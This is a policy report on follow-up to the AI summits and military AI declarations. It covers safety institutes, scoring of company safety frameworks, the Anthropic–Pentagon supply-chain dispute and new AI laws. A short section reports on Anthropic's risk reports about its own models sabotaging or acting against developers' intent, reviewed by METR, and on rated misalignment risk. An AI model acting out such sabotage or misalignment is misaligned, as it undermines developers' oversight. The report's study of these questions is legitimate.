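Britain turned a government taskforce on frontier AI into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute, part of the science and technology department, tests models for dangerous abilities, does its own research, and has released its testing software for others to use. The United States announced an institute of the same name on 1 November 2023, within the Commerce Department's standards agency. Other governments followed, including Japan in February 2024 and Canada and South Korea that November. Canada gave its institute an initial budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

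These bodies are permanent in that they have staff and budgets, but most depend on a minister's decision, so a later minister can change their work without asking the other summit governments.

Both of the first two institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and serious crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute had studied weapons and cyber risks from the start, so the change mainly narrowed its existing mission.

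The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its task of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also directed it to assess foreign rivals' AI systems and oppose what he regarded as burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. That September the center published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The center can still do good technical work, but other governments have more reason to ask whose interests it serves.

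The institutes' network began at the second AI summit, where ten states and the EU agreed in the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States hosted the network's first official meeting six months later, with nine countries and the EU as founding members. Kenya was one of them, which makes it one of the few governments outside the richest countries with an active role in both tracks.

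The network is a working group of institutions. Its members have tested the same models together and compared their methods, including for models used in different languages. This matters because two governments can't agree on whether a model is dangerous if their tests produce different results. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the technical work accurately and leaves out "safety", a word the American government had already dropped.

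None of these bodies runs the summits. Switzerland plans to hold the next one in Geneva in June 2027, about ten weeks after Nairobi. As host, it will largely decide how much of the earlier agenda to revive, including the shared risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul.

### Money, mandates and changes of government

The table compares the main bodies. Where a budget is unconfirmed, the table lists whoever runs the body. A dash means the information is unconfirmed or the question does not apply.

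| Body | Kind | Who pays or runs it | Fixed mandate | Published | Outlived a change of government in its founding state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration plenary and groups | Repeat meeting; working groups | Run by the United States, with five other states leading groups | No | No joint product identified | No |
| REAIM summits | Repeat meeting | Run by each host with its partners | No, one summit at a time | Three outcome documents | Yes, Netherlands, 2024 |
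| REAIM regional consultations | Repeat meeting | Run by REAIM hosts and partner states | Tied to the summits | Report on the 2025 round | – |
| Global Commission | Working group | Mandated by the Dutch government | Two years | *Responsible by Design*, 2025 | Yes, Netherlands, 2024 |
| UNIDIR centre | Permanent institution | Run by UNIDIR | Permanent | – | – |
| UNIDIR industry framework | Working group | Run by UNIDIR and the UN human rights office | – | Voluntary guidelines, 2026 | – |
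| International AI Safety Report | Working group | Britain provides the secretariat | No, an edition before each summit since Seoul | One interim and two full editions; two updates | Yes, Britain, 2024 |
| British institute | Permanent institution | British government | No | Test results, research and software | Yes, 2024 |
| American institute | Permanent institution | US Commerce Department | No | Evaluations and technical guidance | Yes, 2025, with a new mission |
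| Institutes' network | Working group | Run by its members | No | Joint testing results | Yes, United States, 2025 |

The Global Commission is the only body in the table with a fixed term. It delivered its report and had no further task, so its end should not count as a failure of follow-up. The Political Declaration's process is the only one that clearly stopped with its work unfinished.

### Dependence on a single sponsor

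An obvious explanation for that failure is that the declaration depended on the United States, which had written the text, organized the plenary and supplied much of the expertise. Although the declaration had 58 endorsers and six governments leading working groups, the others stopped work on it when the United States did.

REAIM, which has had a different host for each summit, seems to confirm the explanation. The Netherlands changed government in July 2024 and South Korea in June 2025, yet they jointly sponsored the UN's December 2025 resolution on military AI. REAIM also continued despite a loss of American interest. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn note that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations to A Coruña than to Seoul. They argue that middle powers had led REAIM from the start and could continue without worrying about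 how much the great powers participate.

Rotating hosts has drawbacks. REAIM has twice gone months after a summit without a confirmed next host, and each new host has to build its own team. The series could also end quietly if no government volunteers. So far, though, losing any one participant has not stopped it.

The British institute does not fit the explanation. It depends on one government for its money, staff and legal existence, yet it survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024. This was a fairly easy test, because Labour also took the risks of frontier AI seriously and had no reason to close an institute that was giving it technical advice.

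The American institute is a better test because it depended on the same government as the Political Declaration. Vice President Harris announced the institute on the same day as the first endorsements of the revised declaration, and both later passed to an administration that disliked much of its predecessor's AI policy. That administration suspended the declaration's process but kept the institute, after rewriting its mission. Dependence on one sponsor therefore can't explain why only the institute continued.

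A better explanation is that the institute was more useful to the Trump administration than the declaration's process, and less likely to lapse. The administration could use the institute's testers to examine Chinese models and work with American companies. It had less use for a diplomatic forum on responsible military AI while the Pentagon was loosening its own constraints. The institute also had employees and continuing work, so closing it would have taken a decision, whereas the declaration's process could lapse if nobody called the next meeting.

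Relying on a single sponsor is therefore most dangerous for repeat meetings and the working groups that report to them. More hosts would help if they took over early. If Canada or Austria had held a second plenary before the American election of November 2024, another government would at least have had the contacts and experience to organize a third. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could absorb some of the declaration's capacity-building work. This would be easier than reviving the declaration's own process, because many governments take part in both.

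For institutions, the greater risk is a change of purpose. The British and American institutes kept their staff but lost part of their original missions, and the other governments that had welcomed them at the summits had no say in it. The International AI Safety Report faces the same risk, and it could also lose its host. Its panel draws on some thirty countries, but if Britain withdrew the secretariat, one of the others would have to take over the work. No endorser of the Political Declaration took over that declaration's work in 2025.

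## Who can check whether the promises are kept

No follow-up body on either track is responsible for judging whether a state or company has kept its promises. The Political Declaration's working groups exchanged advice, and the AI institutes test models but do not grade developers against the Seoul text. Researchers and campaign groups have partly filled the gap for companies by scoring their published safety frameworks, but nobody appears to have done the same for armed forces.

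The table shows how the four parts of accountability apply to a state that endorsed the Political Declaration and to a company that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

| Question | State | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports? | The government, which decides what information is "appropriate" to release | The company, which may withhold commercial secrets and anything that would increase risk |
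| To whom? | No named body; other endorsers could ask questions at the plenary, which met once | The public, with more detail for trusted parties such as the home government |
| Against what standard? | Ten general measures | Mainly thresholds that the company sets for itself |
| With what consequence? | None in the text | None in the text |

A company has to disclose more than a state does, but it also writes most of the standard it is judged by. An army can't rewrite the military declaration's ten measures, but they are loose enough that it would rarely need to change them to comply.

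A company that breaks a promise may still lose customers or staff, and a defence minister may face questions in parliament. But someone first has to find out what happened, which is much harder with an army than with a company.

### How many companies published a framework

At least six of the sixteen original signatories missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. Only ten had published one by the end of that year.

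The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test just after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

The number of published frameworks then stopped growing. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in both the March and December 2025 editions of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten came from original signatories and two from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later.

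That left eight of the twenty signatories. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The six included all three Chinese signatories. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral was still able to sign the Paris Call that November, at a meeting hosted by its own government.

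A published framework may also lack what the company promised in Seoul. METR lists nine of the twelve frameworks as having capability thresholds, nine as having conditions for halting deployment, and eight as having conditions for halting development. Only six companies are on all three lists: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So at the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had a framework with the main elements of the Seoul text. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the six companies have since weakened their promises to halt.

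### What the grading studies measured

Several studies have done more than count documents. One of them, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

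The study compares a two-year-old practice with industries that have managed risk for decades, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that companies kept 18 percent of their promises. It acknowledges that low scores may be natural at this stage. But a company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 54 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be blamed on the difficulty of the subject, since other companies already do better.

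The study also found that the commitments were often too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had done it. A low score is a less serious problem for accountability, because readers can still criticize a promise that is weak but specific.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades conduct more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The reviewers graded only the areas they knew, decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved, and had their grades averaged. These are the results for safety frameworks and overall:

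| Company | Joined in Seoul or later | Framework published by June 2026 | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
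| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got the same grade for their frameworks, although only Z.ai had promised to publish one. The institute attributes both grades largely to Chinese regulation. Having a framework did not guarantee a good grade. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

The index is somewhat biased towards the institute's own priorities. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call organized by the institute to prohibit superintelligence for now. A company could reasonably decline both and still run a careful safety programme. But these are two of 37 indicators, and the top of the index's ranking matches that of the 2025 study, which used different criteria.

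Companies made an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, starting in 2023, with no plan for checking whether they were kept. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each of 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 54 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

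The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero meant that Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. The researchers recognize this problem, and point out that the companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence. They criticize mainly the White House, for collecting the promises without creating a way to monitor them. They recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment.

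All these studies rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute also surveyed the nine companies, but only five answered, and it says it must assume that official reports are truthful. Grading can show that a document is missing or a clause is empty, but not whether engineers followed a good framework when a test result was worse than expected.

### Three disputed cases

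#### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document that summarizes a model's tests and limitations. It published a short one about three weeks later and more detail after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments.

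Google had at first said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In response to the letter, it said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The parliamentarians had a good argument from the purpose of the commitments. A report on a model's limitations is most useful before people start using the model, and the public could already use this one, whatever Google called the release. Their argument from the wording was weaker, because the companies promised in Seoul to report publicly on their models but didn't say when. The British government had announced the commitments but had no role in judging whether companies kept them, and it is not known to have ruled on the complaint.

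#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

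Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost". They made the same criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and urged Anthropic to reverse its decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

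Anthropic's argument about competition has some merit, since one company's pause would do little to reduce risks from other companies' models. But the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic could reply that the same text lets its approach "evolve" if it explains the change publicly, which it did. Both readings are possible, and no one has the authority to decide which is correct.

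An outside reviewer must also track revisions to the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026, two more versions in April, another in May, and then version 3.4. Frequent revision may improve a policy, but anyone accusing the company of a breach must first establish which version applied at the time.

#### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has also let an outside organization, METR, examine evidence that the public can't see. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that the company's own models would take harmful actions their developers did not intend. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

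Later reviews had some influence on what Anthropic published. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, received a revised version from the company, and expected the public report to change accordingly. In May, METR (2026) followed a similar process for a report on the risks of automating AI research. Both times, METR published its original and updated reviews with an appendix on the differences.

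The August 2026 risk report was much larger. It runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still support "very low". Readers who can't see the confidential evidence have little way to judge such a change.

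METR's reviews are the closest either track has come to accountability. Anthropic reported on its conduct to METR, an expert body that saw material withheld from the public and published its own assessment. But METR could not impose a penalty, and it depends on Anthropic for that material. A company that disliked a review could share less next time. The arrangement also covers only one company, and the developers with the weakest safety practices have the least reason to copy it.

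### What armed forces have published

Armed forces have published more about their rules than about how they apply them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is public. Australia described its legal review procedure in a 2018 paper for the CCW talks. In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, a rulebook on dependable AI under which defence organizations appoint senior officers responsible for it.

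The American and Australian documents predate the revised Political Declaration, so they can't have resulted from it. The British one came a year later and fits several of the ten measures, but Britain had been working on its own AI policy for years. Even where practice matches the declaration, it is hard to tell whether the declaration made a difference.

Governments rarely disclose how many AI systems their lawyers have reviewed, how many they rejected, or the test results. The submissions states sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025 did not fill this gap, because governments chose what to include and nobody had the job of checking the submissions against their earlier promises.

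Researchers could still do some of this work with public documents. They could use Wang and colleagues' method and turn the ten measures into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state has published its military AI policy, named the officials responsible and described its legal reviews. Scoring all 58 endorsers would take time, and a small army with few AI systems might score badly without having done anything wrong. But the scores would at least show which governments endorsed the declaration and then published nothing.

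#### The limits that secrecy imposes

Armed forces have good reason to keep some of this information secret. A report on when a targeting system fails would show an enemy how to make it fail. The same problem arises with nuclear weapons, but Pearson writes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the development of military AI is far more opaque. Under Cold War arms treaties, each side could count the other's missiles and bombers. But counting drones reveals little about their software, which an army can replace overnight.

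A ministry can keep test results secret and still publish its procedures and totals. It could say, for example, that it reviewed twelve systems in a year and sent two back for changes, without naming any of them. It could also let people with security clearances check the details, as national auditors and parliamentary committees already do for other defence programmes. In June 2023, the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI.

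International meetings have not provided a substitute. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, describes the UN exchange on military AI in June 2026. The United States, Israel and most of the large technology companies that supply armed forces did not actively take part. The thirteen sessions dealt almost entirely with states and included little discussion of what governments should require from their suppliers. Joris and colleagues warn that this could leave significant gaps in accountability, because private companies now build and maintain much of the technology.

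### Military law and discipline

Armies have a strong system of accountability that neither declaration created. Soldiers answer to their commanders, who answer to their superiors and eventually to a minister. All are bound by law, including the law of armed conflict, and someone who violates it can lose a command, be dismissed in disgrace or go to prison. A company employee who ignores a safety framework faces no comparable punishment unless they also break a law.

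Supporters of this system can fairly argue that it suits military AI better than outside inspection would, because investigators inside the armed forces can read classified logs and question the crew. An officer who approves a strike remains responsible for it even if software suggested the target. The REAIM texts rely on this principle when they state that humans remain accountable.

The system has worked less well when an error had many causes. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military investigated and released a redacted report, which attributed the attack to human mistakes compounded by equipment failures. Sixteen service members were disciplined, but nobody faced criminal charges. Médecins Sans Frontières had asked for an independent investigation and did not get one.

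No AI system caused the Kunduz attack, but it could be even harder to blame individuals for a failure involving AI. Suppose a targeting model misidentifies a building because its developers trained it on old images. The testers had too little time to catch the error, and the officer trusted the model because it had been right all week. Each made a small mistake, and perhaps none committed an offence. The Political Declaration's measures on testing and defined uses concern the institution's conduct, but a court martial is designed to judge a person's.

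### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved a general-purpose model covered by the summit commitments and a military covered by the declarations. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to an April 2026 order by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

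Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's later opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials in January to put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

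On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also cancelled its contracts with the company and stopped other contractors from subcontracting to Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit.

#### The two positions

The Pentagon's main argument was about control. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a statement by Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell had said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in either prohibited use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway.

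Officials also worried about reliability. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael noted that Anthropic could change its models' guardrails and weights. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made the department doubt that the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'"

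Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defended the government's position on democratic grounds. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that a company embedded in military systems should not have "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can hold officials responsible but not companies.

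Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Anthropic also considered the designation a punishment for its views on AI safety. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

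The department said it did not want to do what Anthropic prohibited, so the two sides were closer on the uses themselves than the argument suggested. They disagreed about who would decide whether a particular operation was prohibited. The lawsuits concerned the department's power to designate Anthropic a security risk and exclude it from the supply chain. The department did not need that designation just to stop buying Claude.

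#### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order that stopped military contractors from doing any business with it.

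On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to stop it from working. The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, and that the department had ample support for its conclusion. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not the open enforcement of restrictions that a customer dislikes.

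On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) described a rehearing as likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

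#### Which promises applied

Several limits on the use of Claude existed at the same time, but only some of them were enforceable:

| Limit | Who accepted it | What it covered | Who could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration | United States | Defined uses, testing and safeguards for military AI | No one outside the US government |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Anthropic | Severe risks from the model, with no specific rule on weapons or surveillance | No one outside Anthropic |
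| Anthropic's contract terms | Anthropic and its customer | The two prohibited uses | Anthropic, by suing or refusing to supply |
| US law and the law of armed conflict | Binding without endorsement | Any unlawful use | Courts, Congress and military commanders, depending on the rule |

A contract for "any lawful use" fits poorly with the Political Declaration's measure calling for "explicit, well-defined uses". It doesn't prove a breach, because the department could sign a broad contract and still define and test each use internally. Other endorsers had no way to find out whether it did, and by then the United States had suspended the meetings where they might have asked.

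The Seoul commitments were of little help to Anthropic, because its two prohibitions came from its own terms and it could have dropped both without violating anything it had signed in Seoul. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta moved away from earlier bans on military applications from 2024 to 2026. The institute's reviewers also criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", even though it had kept the two prohibitions.

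The contract terms were the strongest of the voluntary limits, but Anthropic may have been unable to tell whether its customer followed them. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the war with Iran. He did not know how the military had used the system, but he maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision. Even if that is correct, the company was relying on the military's account of what the human did.

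The appeals court majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever. This gave Anthropic some power to enforce its limits, and the department treated that power as a security risk.

The heaviest penalty in any of these cases therefore fell on a company that had refused to remove a restriction. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. If every supplier accepts "any lawful use", the only limits on how the American military uses their models will be US law and the military's own rules.

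## Whether the promises became legal obligations

A company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and sells a highly capable model in the European Union now has a legal duty to assess and reduce the model's severe risks. The European Commission can fine it for failing to do so. California, New York and South Korea have passed laws with related duties. The military declarations have no counterpart in law. The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on military AI every year since 2024, but they are not binding. A treaty conference on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate binding rules.

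The frontier laws are not proof that the Seoul commitments became legal obligations. Legislators were already working on AI when the companies signed, and some of these laws might have been much the same without the summit.

### Routes to a binding rule

The ways a commitment can become a legal obligation differ mainly in whom they bind. A treaty or contract binds only the parties that agree to it, while a statute or regulation also binds companies that refused to sign the original pledge.

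Customary international law is another possible route, but it is unlikely to make these commitments binding in the near future. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, so lawyers look for evidence of both the practice and the belief. The military declarations are poor evidence of the belief because their endorsers describe them as non-binding, and armed forces publish too little for anyone to establish the practice. Even if a customary rule did form, a state that had consistently objected while it was forming could usually avoid being bound by it.

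Most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, however strong their language. In December 2025 the Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The nine included France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The resolution created no new legal duty for any of these 171 states, including the 118 that supported it.

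### A test for causation

A binding law counts as hardening only if its content came from the voluntary commitment. Three questions help to decide this:

- **Text:** Does the law reuse the wording of the pledge, or at least its particular combination of ideas?
- **Citation:** Did the people who drafted the law cite the pledge?
- **Alternative history:** Would a similar law probably have come anyway?

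Similar wording in pledges and laws is easy to find, but it does not prove that a law came from a pledge, because both can copy an older source. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, both before the Seoul summit. A law that requires safety frameworks with risk thresholds may therefore owe more to the companies' own policies than to the commitments governments had them sign.

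When legislators cite a pledge, that is evidence that it influenced the law, but they sometimes cite one to defend a bill they had already written. The most important question is what would have happened without the pledge. Nobody can answer it with certainty, but earlier drafts are the best guide. If a legislature was considering the same duty before the pledge existed, the pledge can at most have changed the details or made the law easier to pass.

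### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a rough measure of the computing power used. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce their risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

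The Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum would be 300 million euros.

These duties closely resemble the Seoul promises to assess risks and take precautions, but they cannot have come from Seoul. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the European Parliament added rules for the models behind chatbots in June 2023, and negotiators settled the main terms that December. The EU's member governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened.

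The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a better candidate. Independent experts drafted it after the Seoul summit, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It explains how a provider can meet the Act's duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework and defines levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do. The company proceeds with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is very close to the procedure companies accepted in Seoul.

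The Code also fills two gaps in the Seoul text. In Seoul, companies promised to manage "severe" risks without defining them. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies also send their frameworks, and a report on each model, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. In Seoul they had promised to publish their frameworks but not to submit them to a regulator.

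The Code therefore passes the test of text, but the evidence on citation is indirect. The AI Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it arranged the drafting, and the Seoul commitments were the most detailed international approach to severe risks at the time. The Act already provided for a code, so one would have been written without Seoul. But without the Seoul deadline, fewer companies would probably have published frameworks for the drafters to learn from. Seoul's most likely effect was on the Code's structure.

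The Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both companies, and a provider that rejects the Code must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. The Act also covers developers that never signed in Seoul, such as Alibaba, if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

### California and New York

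California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, comes closest to making the central Seoul promise compulsory. Since 1 January 2026, large frontier developers have had to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures its model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

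The duty to follow the framework is the most important addition. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its own framework faced criticism. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The state's law also requires companies to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

A company can still rewrite its framework under SB 53, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to remove its unilateral promise to pause would be allowed under that rule as long as the company published its reasons in time. SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, but it preserves much of the freedom they kept in Seoul, where they said their approaches "may evolve".

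The evidence that the Seoul commitments led to SB 53 is mixed. The law uses many of the same ideas as the Seoul text, including thresholds, precautions, internal governance and outside assessment. In their findings, the legislators noted that major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. Seoul had encouraged more companies to adopt that practice, but a reference to the practice is weaker evidence than a reference to the summit itself.

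California would probably have legislated even without the summit commitments. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. That bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. The voluntary frameworks may have helped SB 53 pass, because legislators could ask companies to do what many already claimed to be doing.

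New York's RAISE Act has even less connection to Seoul. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which resembled the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the bar and brought the text close to California's SB 53, the immediate source of the final law.

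The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

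### South Korea

South Korea co-hosted the summit at which companies made their commitments, and its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months later, in December 2024. The act's text provides little evidence of a connection to the commitments, although the timing suggests one. The act requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, run a system for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. It does not require them to publish a framework, set thresholds or stop development.

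Korean legislators had also been working on AI bills for several years, and a parliamentary subcommittee approved a combined bill in February 2023. Korea would almost certainly have passed a general AI law without the Seoul summit. The summit may have influenced the specific duty for very large models, but the EU had recently adopted a similar rule, which is at least as plausible a source.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and its penalties are small. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 US dollars. A developer that neglects its safety duties would normally face a fine only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

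The table compares the four laws.

| Law | Duty that matches a Seoul pledge | Who is covered | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks, report incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
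| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and annual revenue above 500 million dollars | 1 million dollars per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers, on terms close to California's | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
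| South Korea AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations that meet further criteria | 30 million won | In force since January 2026; no fines in the first year |

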